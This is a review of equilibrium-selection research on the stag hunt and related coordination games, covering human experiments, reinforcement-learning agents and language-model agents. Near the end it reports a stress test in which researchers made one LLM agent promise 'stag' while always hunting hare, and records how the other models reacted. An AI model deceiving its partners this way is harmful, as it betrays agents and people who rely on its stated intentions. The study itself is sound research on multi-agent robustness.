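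In 2001, Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John van Huyck compared three games with the same 80 percent threshold, and so the same basins of attraction, but different losses. Two stag hunters got 45 each in every game, while two hare hunters got 40, 20 or 12 each. A hare hunter who switched to stag alone lost that whole payoff, and a stag hunter who switched to hare alone lost 10, 5 or 3. Behaviour settled faster when the losses were larger, which further supports the view that how often people make a mistake depends on how much they lose by it. Across the three games, the share choosing stag fell from 63 percent to 24 percent over 75 rounds.

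These results gave risk dominance a strong reputation, which later data have weakened. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight experiments with 970 participants and 18 treatments. None let participants exchange messages or stay with the same partner. In the two treatments where stag was risk-dominant, most people chose it by the eighth round. But where hare was risk-dominant, the share choosing stag ranged from 0 to 100 percent across sessions.

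The size of stag's basin of attraction did better than a simple yes-or-no test of risk dominance. It is the highest probability of the other player choosing hare at which stag is still a best response, so in the original stag hunt it is 1/3. The larger the basin, the more people chose stag, and the relationship grew stronger with experience. Most of the earlier games had similar basins, however, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment with a wider range. Each participant played 16 stag hunts at once for 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. Two stag hunters always got 90 each and two hare hunters 60 each. Here are eight of the games:

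| Lone stag hunter gets | Hare hunter gets from a stag hunter | Basin of stag | Chose stag, round 1 | Chose stag, round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 | 0.09 | 40% | 9% |
| 40 | 85 | 0.20 | 60% | 50% |
| 10 | 65 | 0.33 | 44% | 10% |
| 30 | 65 | 0.45 | 56% | 36% |
| 20 | 45 | 0.53 | 59% | 40% |
| 10 | 25 | 0.57 | 63% | 57% |
| 30 | 45 | 0.60 | 74% | 80% |
| 40 | 25 | 0.76 | 84% | 97% |

The third game has the same threshold of 2/3 as the original stag hunt, and stag almost disappeared. In the fifth, stag was risk-dominant but still lost its majority. Sessions of the sixth game varied widely around the average, with stag rising above 90 percent in one and falling below 20 percent in another.

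The second game doesn't fit the pattern. It has a smaller basin than the third, but five times as many players kept hunting stag. One plausible reason is that players lost fewer points for mistakes, so they had less reason to abandon stag quickly. A player who deserted stag alone lost 5 points and one who deserted hare alone lost 20, compared with 25 and 50 in the third game.

The players' attitudes to risk don't seem to explain the results. In some sessions, Dal Bó and colleagues paid people in chances of winning a fixed prize. This removes the reason for a risk-averse player to favour hare, but behaviour barely changed.

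The number of games on the screen mattered much more. When other participants played only one of the 16 games, far more of them chose stag. In a game with a basin of 0.38, stag reached high levels when people played only that game, but just 20 percent chose it in the last round when the game was one of 16. Dal Bó and colleagues suspected that a heavier mental load caused the difference, but adding three more actions to the single games had little effect. Whatever the cause, two groups with the same payoffs chose differently because of the other games on their screens, and Harsanyi and Selten's theory doesn't allow for that.

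### Does the size of the prize matter?

Two games from an experiment by Kendall, which Silva reanalyses, come close to a direct test of best-reply invariance, one of the axioms behind risk dominance. Silva's figures imply that in either game a player loses 11 by switching alone from stag to hare when both are playing stag, and 13 by switching alone from hare to stag when both are playing hare. The two games therefore have the same best responses, and hare is slightly risk-dominant in both. But if both players switch from hare to stag, each gains 1 in the first game and 71 in the second.

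People played the two games differently. In the first, 64 percent chose stag in the opening round and 50 percent in the last of 75 rounds. In the second, the share rose from 81 to 88 percent. There were only four sessions of each game, and those of the first ended far apart, with one entirely at stag and another almost entirely at hare. Still, we would expect this difference if some players reason about what is best for the pair, as Bacharach proposed, and it is hard to reconcile with an axiom that ignores the shared gain.

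Silva then tested a measure that includes this gain on ten experiments, with 33 games and more than 2,500 participants. First rescale the payoffs so that stag pays 1 if both hunt it and 0 to a lone hunter. Let α be the payoff when both hunt hare and β the payoff to a hare hunter whose partner hunts stag. Silva's "relative salience" of stag is

[e / (e + e^α)] ÷ [e^α / (e^α + e^(1 − β))].

The first bracket compares stag's best payoff with hare's. The second compares the losses from deviating alone from each equilibrium. A value above 1 favours stag.

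This measure predicted final choices better than the size of the basin, which did not significantly improve the predictions once the measure was in the model. On average, stag kept a majority in Silva's data only when the value was above roughly 1.15, while most people soon turned to hare when it was below 1. The original stag hunt, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.75, has a value of about 1.11, so either outcome is plausible. The measure still needs testing on new data, because Silva proposed it when many of these results were already known.

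### Testing global games

In *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) compared people who all saw the true state of an economy with people who each saw a noisy private signal of it. In theory, their behavior should differ greatly, because groups with common information could settle almost anywhere in the range where an attack might succeed.

The observed differences were small. With common information, groups still coordinated on a threshold. This threshold was about as predictable as with private information, but further from the global-game solution, towards the payoff-dominant equilibrium. When the experimenters changed the payoffs, behaviour changed as the theory of global games predicts.

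This result supports using the theory for forecasts, but it raises doubts about the theory's explanation. If private noise removed the other equilibria, people with common information should have been much harder to predict, and they were not. People may instead be using a simpler rule that happens to give an answer similar to the theory's.

Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, found evidence that players follow a simple rule. They treat every possible share of others choosing an action as equally likely, and pick the best response. In symmetric games with two actions, this rule leads to the same choice as global-game selection. The two can differ when players have different payoffs, and in games Heinemann designed to make them differ, the simple rule predicted individual choices better than global-game selection did. People therefore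 behave as if they were very unsure about each other, without going through the long chains of reasoning that the theory uses to derive that uncertainty.

Other results are less favourable to either version. Bolle studied projects that succeed only if enough people contribute, and in one case the choices clearly contradicted both risk dominance and global games. Harsanyi and Selten's full theory accounted for 40 percent of decisions in the two treatments closest to symmetric.

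The most striking exception comes from an experiment that Frederick Rankin, John van Huyck and Raymond Battalio published in 2000. Groups of eight played 75 stag hunts in changing pairs. Stag paid 1 if both chose it and 0 to a lone hunter, and hare always paid x, which took a new random value between 0 and 1 each round. The experimenters also scrambled the labels, so nobody could simply repeat an earlier action. Risk dominance and global games both put the switch from stag to hare at x = 0.5. Devetag and Ortmann report how often people chose stag:

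| | x below 0.5 | x above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 rounds | 85% | 65% |
| Last 10 rounds | almost 100% | about 90% |

So people learned to choose stag even when hare was the safer action, as payoff dominance predicts. The payoffs and labels kept changing, so people could carry only a principle from one round to the next, such as choosing whatever is best for both. In about half the rounds, following that principle added no risk, which gave people a chance to learn that others followed it. They also knew that they would keep meeting the same seven people. In the experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues, where people also faced many related games but never met the same partner twice, stag became rarer on average.

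### What restores the better equilibrium

Communication helps players coordinate, especially when both can send messages. In the game of Cooper and colleagues, coordination failure remained significant when only one player could send a message, but disappeared when both could. This is probably because a one-way message reassures only the listener, and the speaker still has to hope the listener believed it. Aumann's objection to promises of stag doesn't apply to this game, because hare paid 800 whatever the partner did. Clark, Kay and Sefton observed fragile agreements in a version where the objection does apply, since hare paid 900 against a stag hunter and 700 against a hare hunter.

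Even simple messages can be enough to help larger groups coordinate. Before the minimum and median games, Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann let players announce, at no cost, the level they intended to choose. Many groups that would otherwise have moved to lower levels or stayed at a worse equilibrium quickly converged on the best one.

Expecting to meet the same partner again changes behaviour from the first round. Kenneth Clark and Martin Sefton compared stag hunts with fixed and changing partners. In the first round, 60 percent of people with a fixed partner chose stag, the risky action, compared with 30 percent of those with changing partners. Someone who chooses stag alone loses the same amount in that round either way, but with a fixed partner the choice can also serve as a signal for later rounds.

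Large groups can sustain high effort in the minimum-effort game if they start small. Roberto Weber found that a pair that had established high effort could add members one at a time and keep effort high, provided that growth was slow and each newcomer knew the group's history. Newcomers can see that the others already choose high effort, while members of a group that starts at full size have to trust many strangers at once.

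A good precedent is less reliable when the payoffs change. Duffy and Fehr (2014), in *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, had groups of ten switch between a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. The games differed only in the payoff for deserting a cooperative partner, which in the dilemma is higher than the payoff for staying. Efficient play in the stag hunt never carried over to the dilemma, even though the repeated dilemma also had an efficient equilibrium. Inefficient play in the dilemma usually didn't carry over to the stag hunt either, so these groups escaped a bad precedent more easily than groups in the median game, whose payoffs stayed the same.

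Auctioning places in the game produced one of the largest improvements in coordination. In 1993 van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had 18 people bid each round for nine places in the median game. Crawford reports that all eight groups bid the price up to a level they could recover only at the best equilibrium, then reached that equilibrium within three to five rounds. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 but only $1.20 if everyone chose 6, so anyone who paid more than $1.20 must have expected the others to choose 7.

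Some of the improvement comes from selection, because the most optimistic people bid the most. But Crawford argues that the groups did much better than this alone would explain. Players also seem to have read the price as a sign of what the others intended, which helped them coordinate. Harsanyi and Selten's theory rules out this kind of inference from an earlier move.

Changing the payoffs can also help groups reach better equilibria. Jordi Brandts and David Cooper found that groups reached high effort more often when the reward for it increased and the payoff at the lowest-effort equilibrium stayed the same. Le Lec, Matthey and Rydval (2023) let group members pay to punish one another after each round of a minimum-effort game. Effort rose substantially in groups that had mostly settled into poor equilibria. Letting members send free messages after each round raised effort only temporarily.

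Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis (2025), in *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games*, had groups bargain over how to divide what they produced instead of sharing it equally. They expected that this could help or hurt coordination, because bargaining lets a group give less to those who contributed least but also makes the return on effort less certain. In their experiment, bargaining improved coordination.

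### Is failure the rule or the exception?

The two classic sets of experiments from the early 1990s led many economists to conclude that coordination failure is common. After reviewing the later work, Devetag and Ortmann conclude instead that failure is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Most of the changes that help people coordinate, such as letting them talk, watch each other and meet repeatedly, also make an experiment more like ordinary life.

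The results in Silva's pooled data are much worse. On average, the share of people choosing stag fell from 61 percent in the first round to 37 percent in the last, and in 71 percent of sessions at least half the players ended up choosing hare. This is compatible with Devetag and Ortmann's assessment, because Silva included only games designed to favour hare on grounds of risk and left out experiments with messages or fixed partners. The experiments that remained lacked most of the features on Devetag and Ortmann's list.

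Their claim about the world outside the laboratory is harder to assess. They acknowledge that researchers had done little to match laboratory payoffs and group sizes to real cases, and without such a match nobody can say how often real groups face the harder conditions. Colleagues in a small team can talk, see who is working and expect to meet tomorrow. Thousands of speculators deciding whether to attack a currency have few of these advantages, so the experiments with gloomier results are probably a better guide to their behavior.

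## Which equilibrium reinforcement learners settle into

A reinforcement learner is a program that tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those with higher rewards. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. When several of these programs, called agents, play the same game, the simplest approach is to make them independent learners, which means each adjusts to its own rewards and treats the others as part of the environment. Independent learners start by acting almost at random, whereas people in coordination experiments often start by aiming for the best equilibrium. In the stag hunt, this random start usually leads the learners to settle on hare.

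### An untrained partner makes hare look better

*Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) uses the payoffs of the original stag hunt to explain why learners tend to settle on hare. An untrained agent hunts stag about half the time. With such a partner, stag earns 4 × 0.5 = 2 on average and hare earns 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the first updates make both agents more likely to hunt hare. This lowers the return from stag further. Once each agent hunts stag only 40 percent of the time, stag earns 1.6 and hare earns 2.4.

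Many algorithms use policy gradients, adjusting the policy in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. In the stag hunt, an agent's policy moves towards stag only while its partner hunts stag more than 2/3 of the time, so the outcome depends on where both policies start. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents in a stag hunt from every point on a 21 by 21 grid of starting probabilities. Ordinary policy gradients reached the cooperative equilibrium from 27.0 percent of these starting points.

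A calculation for the original stag hunt gives a similar figure. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes a simple rule called cross-learning. If each update is very small, this rule follows the replicator equation, under which an action becomes more common in proportion to how much it outperforms the average. Let p and q be the agents' starting probabilities of hunting stag. They both end up hunting stag if

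p² + pq + q² > p + q,

which holds for about 26 percent of starting pairs. An agent that starts at 0.5 needs a partner that starts above 0.81. By comparison, best responses lead straight to stag from 1/9 of all pairs, and the tracing procedure leads there from 1/6.

### The climbing game

Researchers already knew of the problem in the 1990s. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) studied the climbing game, in which two agents each have three actions and always receive the same reward. The table also shows the average reward of each action against a partner that chooses at random.

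| | Column: A | Column: B | Column: C | Row agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| **Row: B** | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| **Row: C** | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |
| **Column agent's average** | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 | |

Both agents would do best by choosing A, but C has the highest average payoff for each of them, so they first settle on C and earn 5. This isn't an equilibrium, and the column agent soon discovers that B earns 6 against C. The row agent then discovers that B earns 7 against B, and they stay there. To reach 11, both would have to switch to A at once, because if only one switches, they both earn −30.

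Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, call this problem relative overgeneralisation, where agents prefer a worse equilibrium because their own actions in it do better against arbitrary actions by their partners. They note that it requires at least three actions per agent, which is true when all rewards are shared. With two actions, a mismatch that favours the worse action for one agent favours the better action for the other, so random play cannot draw both agents to the worse equilibrium. The problem can arise with only two actions in the stag hunt because a mismatch pays 3 to the agent that hunts hare and 0 to the other.

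Seeing the partner's actions helps surprisingly little. Claus and Boutilier also tested joint-action learners, which observe their partner's actions and learn a separate value for each combination. These agents can learn that A with A yields 11, but they still choose by averaging these values over the partner's past actions, so they performed much like independent learners.

The penalty for miscoordination does affect which equilibrium learners reach. In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, two equilibria have a payoff of 10, a safe one has a payoff of 2, and mixing up the two good ones incurs a penalty. Against a partner who acts at random, the safe action yields 2/3 on average and each of the others yields (10 − penalty)/3, so the safe action looks best once the penalty is above 8. The agents reached a good equilibrium less often as the penalty grew, and with a penalty of 100 they were almost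 certain to end up at the safe one.

### Exploration

A learner has to keep trying actions that don't currently look best, or it may never find out that one of them is better. Many algorithms do this by applying the logit rule from the evolutionary models to the agent's estimated rewards. The rule's temperature is 1 divided by its precision, and a higher temperature makes the choices more random.

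Q-learning keeps an estimate of the reward from each action and moves it part of the way towards each new reward. Garrido-Merchán gives the equation that one version of Q-learning follows at a fixed temperature. In the stag hunt, this equation has only one resting point when the temperature is above about 0.32. At a temperature of 1, for example, each agent ends up hunting stag about 20 percent of the time, wherever it starts. Below 0.32, there is also a stable resting point where both agents mostly hunt stag, but agents that began at a high temperature are by then mostly hunting hare. A common schedule, which starts hot and cools slowly, therefore leads agents to hunt hare even if their initial estimates favour stag.

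Garrido-Merchán also works out what happens if exploration never stops and agents reconsider one at a time, using the logit rule. Two stag hunters get 4 each, a lone stag hunter gets 1 and a hare hunter always gets 3, so the threshold for hunting stag is again 2/3. The table gives the long-run shares of time.

| Temperature | Both hunt stag | Both hunt hare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.9% | 42.7% |
| 0.5 | 11.5% | 85.3% |
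| 0.1 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

He concludes that independent learners with persistent exploration select the equilibrium worth 3 over the one worth 4, and that more data, a larger network or a better learning rate won't change this. But these shares describe the very long run. At a temperature of 0.1, a pair that starts at stag stays there for about 44,000 revisions on average, while a pair at hare stays for about 970 million.

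Exploration can also make agents abandon a solution they have found. In a version of the climbing game with noisy rewards, Wei and Luke recorded two agents that preferred A until about step 2,500 and then switched to C. An agent that kept choosing A received very low rewards whenever its partner explored, which eventually lowered its estimate of A's value. Wei and Luke's algorithm reduces this risk by stopping exploration when the temperature is below a minimum.

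Claus and Boutilier proved that both types of learner will eventually play an equilibrium if they reduce exploration in a suitable way, but the proof doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium. As they explore less, each step from a poor combination of actions to a better one also takes longer.

### Optimism, leniency and learning rates

An obvious remedy is to judge an action by its best results instead of its average. In the climbing game, A's best result is 11, so optimistic agents choose A. Several algorithms implement this idea:

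- **Distributed Q-learning** raises an estimate to match any better result and never lowers it.
- **Hysteretic Q-learning** uses a higher learning rate to raise estimates than to lower them.
- **Lenient learning** ignores most poor results early in training, when the partner is still exploring, and gradually starts to count them.

Suppose an agent in the stag hunt raises its estimates with a learning rate of 0.1 and lowers them with a rate of 0.01. Against a partner that chooses at random, its estimates average 3.64 for stag and 2.91 for hare, so it moves towards stag. This agent prefers stag if its partner hunts stag more than 1/6 of the time, compared with 2/3 for an agent with a single learning rate.

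Wei and Luke tested these algorithms in 10,000 runs each, after tuning the settings for each game. The noisy version of the climbing game has the same average rewards as the original, but each combination of actions can give one of two rewards. The figures are the shares of runs that reached the best equilibrium.

| Algorithm | Climbing game | With noisy rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 17% | 18% |
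| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 39% |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 26% |
| Lenient learning | 99.99% | 90% |

Optimistic learners solve the original game almost perfectly but do much worse when rewards are noisy, because they overrate actions that once earned a lucky reward. Lenient learners handle noise better because they eventually return to judging actions by their average reward, and by then their partner has become more predictable.

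Optimistic learners also depend more on their initial estimates. An ordinary Q-learner gradually corrects an estimate that starts too high, but an optimistic one ignores the lower rewards that would correct it. In the climbing game, lenient learning succeeded much less often when its initial estimates were above 10.

Pareto Actor-Critic, an algorithm proposed by Christianos and colleagues, takes optimism further. During training, each agent evaluates an action as if the others will respond in whatever way is best for that agent. Stag is then worth 4 and hare 3, however often the partner hunts hare. The algorithm is meant for no-conflict games, in which all agents have the same favourite outcome. It reached the best equilibrium in all 21 distinct two-by-two games of this kind, and was the only one of eight algorithms to solve three larger tasks.

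This makes payoff dominance a design choice, because an engineer who trains both agents can ensure that they aim for the better equilibrium instead of assuming that they will. The method doesn't suit an agent with an unknown partner. If the partner has already settled on hare, an agent that keeps valuing stag at 4 will keep hunting it and get 0. Evaluating all combinations of actions also takes much more computation as the number of agents grows, so Christianos and colleagues developed an approximate version for larger groups.

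### Risk attitude

Ordinary learners maximise average reward, but a designer can make them seek or avoid risk. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replace the average with

(1/β) × log(average of e^(β × reward)).

A positive β gives more weight to high rewards, a negative β gives more weight to low ones, and as β approaches 0 the formula becomes the ordinary average. In symmetric two-by-two games where one equilibrium pays more and the other is safer in the worst case, there is provably a single cutoff for β. In large populations with rare mistakes, the better-paying equilibrium is stochastically stable when β is above the cutoff, and the safer one is stochastically stable when β is below it.

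In the original stag hunt with uniform mistakes, the cutoff is about 0.28. At this β, agents value an even chance of 4 or 0 at about 2.53, so they don't have to be very risk-seeking. Mohammadi and colleagues found the same pattern with the logit rule, although the cutoff can differ. The result concerns populations that adapt over a very long time, but the researchers note that it agrees with earlier experiments in which risk-seeking learners coordinated more often on the better equilibrium.

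A different kind of caution can improve cooperation. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) tests agents trained to be wary of changes in their partner's behaviour. In a game called Tag, two chasers share a reward when either catches a runner. The paper compares the risk-averse agents with agents trained by independent PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm that trains each agent separately. The PPO agents did well in training but drifted towards free-riding, and their performance fell sharply with an unfamiliar partner and runner. The strategically risk-averse agents scored slightly lower in training but did almost as well with the unfamiliar players. Preparing for an unhelpful partner gives an agent a reason to do more of the work in Tag, because the chasers share the reward, but in the stag hunt it would give the agent a reason to hunt hare.

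### Shared rewards and shared parameters

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave agents a prosocial objective, which is a weighted average of their own reward and their partner's. With equal weights in the original stag hunt, an agent that hunts stag alone values the outcome at 1.5 instead of 0, because its partner gets 3. An agent with these weights prefers stag if its partner hunts stag more than 1/6 of the time. If the partner's reward has more than 2/3 of the weight, the agent prefers stag whatever the partner does.

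Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that making either agent more prosocial enlarges stag's basin of attraction. They also trained policy-gradient agents in a stag hunt where joint hunting paid 2, foraging always paid 1, and the payoff for hunting alone varied. Selfish pairs did badly when hunting alone paid little enough. Making one agent prosocial worked nearly as well as making both prosocial, though it didn't guarantee success. The prosocial agent's own payoff can also rise, because its partner learns to hunt stag in response.

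Engineers often let several agents share the parameters of one neural network, but this alone wouldn't solve the problem. Two hunters that share a policy start at the same probability, but the threshold remains 2/3 if each still learns only from its own reward. Training the shared policy on the pair's total reward lowers the threshold to 1/6, the same as for a prosocial agent with equal weights.

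The next table compares how often a partner must hunt stag in the original game before different learners prefer to hunt stag too. An untrained partner hunts stag about half the time.

| Learner | Partner must hunt stag more than |
|---|---|
| Risk-averse, β = −1 | 96% |
| Ordinary independent learner | 67% |
| Raises estimates ten times as fast as it lowers them | 17% |
| Gives equal weight to both agents' rewards | 17% |
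| Risk-seeking, β = 1 | 16% |
| Assumes the best response from its partner | 0% |

### More agents

With more agents, average payoffs early in learning favour cooperation less. Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested a minimum-effort game in which five agents each choose an effort from 0 to 5 and receive A times the lowest effort, minus their own effort. Suppose an agent raises its effort from 2 to 3 while the others choose at random. With one partner, this raises its average payoff if A is above 2. With four partners, the lowest effort can rise only if all four choose 3 or more, which has probability 1/16, so A must be above 16.

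In this game, making many of the agents prosocial sometimes failed to help. The same was true of a stag hunt in which each of five agents played with all the others. When four of the agents instead played only with a central fifth agent, making that agent prosocial could greatly improve the outcome.

Exploration also becomes a bigger problem with more agents. Wei and Luke point out that if each of n agents explores with probability ε, all of them take their preferred action at once with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. At an exploration rate of 10 percent, this is 81 percent for two agents but only 35 percent for ten. If exploring meant doing something else, ten agents that had all learned to hunt a stag would still fail in nearly two thirds of their attempts when catching it required all ten.

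### How well do risk dominance and stochastic stability predict the outcome?

In symmetric two-by-two games, the risk-dominant action is the best response to a partner who plays each action half the time. An untrained partner does almost exactly that, so risk dominance predicts well where ordinary learners will go from a random start. It predicts much less well from other starting points. In the experiment by Shcherbinin and colleagues, more than a quarter of the starting points led to the cooperative equilibrium, as we would expect from basins of attraction.

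Stochastic stability often correctly predicts which equilibrium reinforcement learners reach, but its explanation doesn't apply to them. In evolutionary models of the stag hunt, hare is selected because populations leave it less often than they leave stag. Reinforcement learners that start at random usually go straight to hare without settling on stag first.

Theories of equilibrium selection differ on the climbing game, whose two equilibria pay 11 and 7. An agent that alone switches to the other equilibrium's action loses 41 if it leaves the equilibrium paying 11 and 37 if it leaves the one paying 7, so the product of deviation losses favours 11. Logit mistakes also select 11 in the long run, because the agents share all rewards and the shared reward is therefore the game's potential. With uniform mistakes and agents that reconsider one at a time, a single mistake is enough to leave either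 equilibrium, so neither is favoured. But the learners in Claus and Boutilier's example settled on 7, and ordinary Q-learning missed the best equilibrium in 83 percent of Wei and Luke's runs.

Harsanyi and Selten's general definition of risk dominance does better. It uses the tracing procedure, whose preliminary beliefs give some weight to C even though C isn't part of either equilibrium. Both players first plan to choose C. The column player switches to B when t reaches about 0.86, and the row player follows at about 0.91, so they finish at 7. The learners took the same steps. As in the minimum-effort experiments, the tracing procedure describes learning well, even though these programs don't reason about each other.

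We should therefore be careful about using a game's potential to predict what learners will do. Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić (2026) give another reason in *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization*. They modify a class of coordination games so that the potential has a single highest point, but report that best-response learning doesn't always reach it when the payoffs aren't smooth.

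### When stag is a long sequence of moves

In most applications of reinforcement learning, agents face many situations and act over many steps, so a strategy like "hunt stag" takes a long sequence of actions to carry out. Suppose that a hunter has four possible moves at each step and needs five correct moves in a row to reach a hare. Random play succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If catching the stag requires both hunters to make five correct moves, random play succeeds about once in a million attempts. The agents will probably learn to catch hares long before they receive any reward for a stag, even if a stag is worth a hundred times as much. We can't predict this from each equilibrium's share of the beliefs in a payoff table.

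The stag hunt can still be a useful model of simpler environments. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained agents in several grid games and an Atari game with a similar conflict between safety and cooperation. Each pair ended up always playing either the safe equilibrium or the risky one, and prosocial agents reached the better outcome more often. *Certifying cooperation*, a 2026 paper on designing cooperative tasks, likewise reports that agents tend to take a non-cooperative option whenever one is available, and it introduces a generator that checks whether a task requires cooperation.

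Removing the safe option doesn't guarantee that agents will find the cooperative one. Shcherbinin and colleagues ran a small test with neural networks in the cooking game Overcooked, in a kitchen where neither agent can prepare a meal alone. Independent PPO had an average final return of 3.10 over 25 runs, but the median was zero. Most pairs had failed to learn the task rather than settled for a safe alternative. The same was true of the variants that took account of the partner's learning, and the highest average among them came almost entirely from one run with a return of 117. Shcherbinin and colleagues could draw the basins of attraction for the simple stag hunt, but not for these networks.

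Large environments also have many more equilibria, including some that rely on habits only the training partners share. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) notes that agents trained together often come to depend on one particular response from their partner. In its experiments with observers and drones, however, independent PPO also learned to coordinate with unfamiliar partners. The same type of algorithm did badly with an unfamiliar partner in Tag, so knowing the type of algorithm isn't enough to predict which kind of equilibrium it will reach.

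## What language-model agents settle into

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. A language-model agent is a program that describes a situation to such a model in words and carries out the action the model chooses. These agents start with human conventions absorbed from text, and quite possibly textbook accounts of the stag hunt, whereas reinforcement learners start with random play. Many agents run on the same model, so an agent may be playing with a copy of itself. Because the game is described to them in words, a change of wording can change their choices even when the payoffs stay the same.

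This makes their behaviour harder to interpret. A group may reach the best equilibrium because its members respond to the payoffs, or because they recall a famous game or share a habit.

### High effort in the minimum-effort game

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 models that anyone can download. Ten copies of a model each chose an effort from 0 to 10, and each received twice the group's lowest effort, minus its own effort. If all ten choose 10, each gets 10, but an agent that chooses 10 when another chooses 0 loses 10. If 0 and 10 were the only options, choosing 10 would be worthwhile only if each of the other nine were at least about 93 percent likely to choose it too. The game's potential is highest when everyone chooses 0.

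Kumar and colleagues put the average effort of human groups in such games at 3 to 4. For the models, 64 percent of results were close to the best outcome, which fits payoff dominance much better than risk dominance. General willingness to cooperate doesn't fully explain this, because only 0.5 percent of results were close to the best outcome when the same models shared a resource and each agent gained by taking more whatever the others did.

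The models may have recalled the analysis of the game, in which the highest effort is the best equilibrium. That would work especially well among copies of the same model, because they would all recall the same thing. They weren't reproducing the human results, since those are a well-known example of coordination failure.

### A habit of paying a fair share

High effort could also come from a habit that depends little on the payoffs. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026) tested this with a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds, every player adds 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability p.

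"Nobody contributes" is an equilibrium at every level of risk. When p is at least 1/2, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone contributes 20. At p = 0.9, players keep 20 each if everyone contributes 20 and an average of 4 if nobody does. At p = 0.1, they do better by contributing nothing, because they keep an average of 36.

Four of the five models contributed about 20 at every positive level of risk. At high risk this is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but at p = 0.1 it isn't an equilibrium. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could only lower their own payoff. Several models could correctly identify which plan had the higher payoff at a given risk, yet their contributions hardly changed. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from low contributions at low risk to a fair share at high risk, and only after the prompt stated that its own final payoff was all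 that mattered.

An equal split is an obvious focal point, and the original prompt hinted at it twice. The prompt also named the game, so the models could have recalled it, but they behaved much the same when neutral wording replaced the name and words such as "disaster". Recalling the correct solution also can't explain why they contributed at zero risk. A similar habit may explain some of the high effort that Kumar and colleagues found, but not the lack of restraint in their resource game.

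Contributing a fixed amount works less well in groups that combine different models. Six agents that each contribute exactly 20 have no margin, so if one partner stops before the last round, the pool ends at 118 and the group fails. Huynh and colleagues found that this often happened in mixed groups.

They also calculated which models would spread if agents copied those with higher payoffs. In a population of six, all in one group, copying favoured the model that contributed least, and groups reached the target less often. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, it favoured the model that contributed exactly its fair share at moderate and high risk.

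A simplified case shows why population size matters. Suppose p is 0.9 and one agent contributes nothing while everyone else contributes 20. Its group collects only 100, so it expects to keep 4 and the other members expect to keep 2. In a population of six, it has the highest expected payoff. In a population of 30, most of the others are in groups that succeed. The agents that contribute 20 average about 16.9, so they have little reason to copy an agent that gets 4.

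### Stag hunts with messages

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) had groups of four different models play a stag hunt for five rounds. A stag hunter got 10 if all four hunted stag and 0 otherwise, while a hare hunter always got 3. Hunting stag therefore has the higher expected payoff if the probability that all three others hunt it is above 0.3. Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance puts that probability at 0.7³, or about 0.34, and so selects stag, while global games put it at 1/4 and so select hare.

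El Mir and colleagues cite an earlier study of this game in which letting each agent broadcast one word raised cooperation from 0 to 96.7 percent. Without messages, then, the agents behaved as the theory of global games predicts, and with messages they usually reached the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Aumann's objection to promises of stag doesn't apply here, because hare yields 3 whatever the other players do.

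In the new experiment, all four agents hunted stag in 77 percent of rounds. The researchers then made one agent announce "stag" but always hunt hare. In the first round, 98 percent of the other agents' choices were still stag. That share fell to 43 percent in the second round and 38 percent in the fifth, even though hunting stag could no longer yield any payoff. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good, while Qwen and Llama usually kept trying stag. Mixtral and DeepSeek averaged a payoff of 2.42 per round, compared with 0.45 for Qwen and Llama.

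GPT-4o doesn't fit neatly into either of these types of behaviour, which El Mir and colleagues describe as stable. It switched permanently in all 27 of its trials in groups of four, counting trials in which it hunted hare from the start, but in only 10 of 27 in groups of five and six.

The next experiment had no hostile agent but limited which messages each agent could see. In a ring, agents saw messages only from their two neighbours. In a star, one central agent saw every message and the others saw only that agent's messages. The table shows how often all four hunted stag.

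| Who sees the messages | Agents told about the limits | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

The ring worked perfectly when agents weren't told about the limits, so missing messages weren't the main problem. El Mir and colleagues suggest that telling agents about the limits made them worry about what the unseen players intended. But the prompts in the right-hand column also left out the number of players. Cooperation was higher with those prompts even when everyone saw every message, so the change in wording may explain part of the difference.

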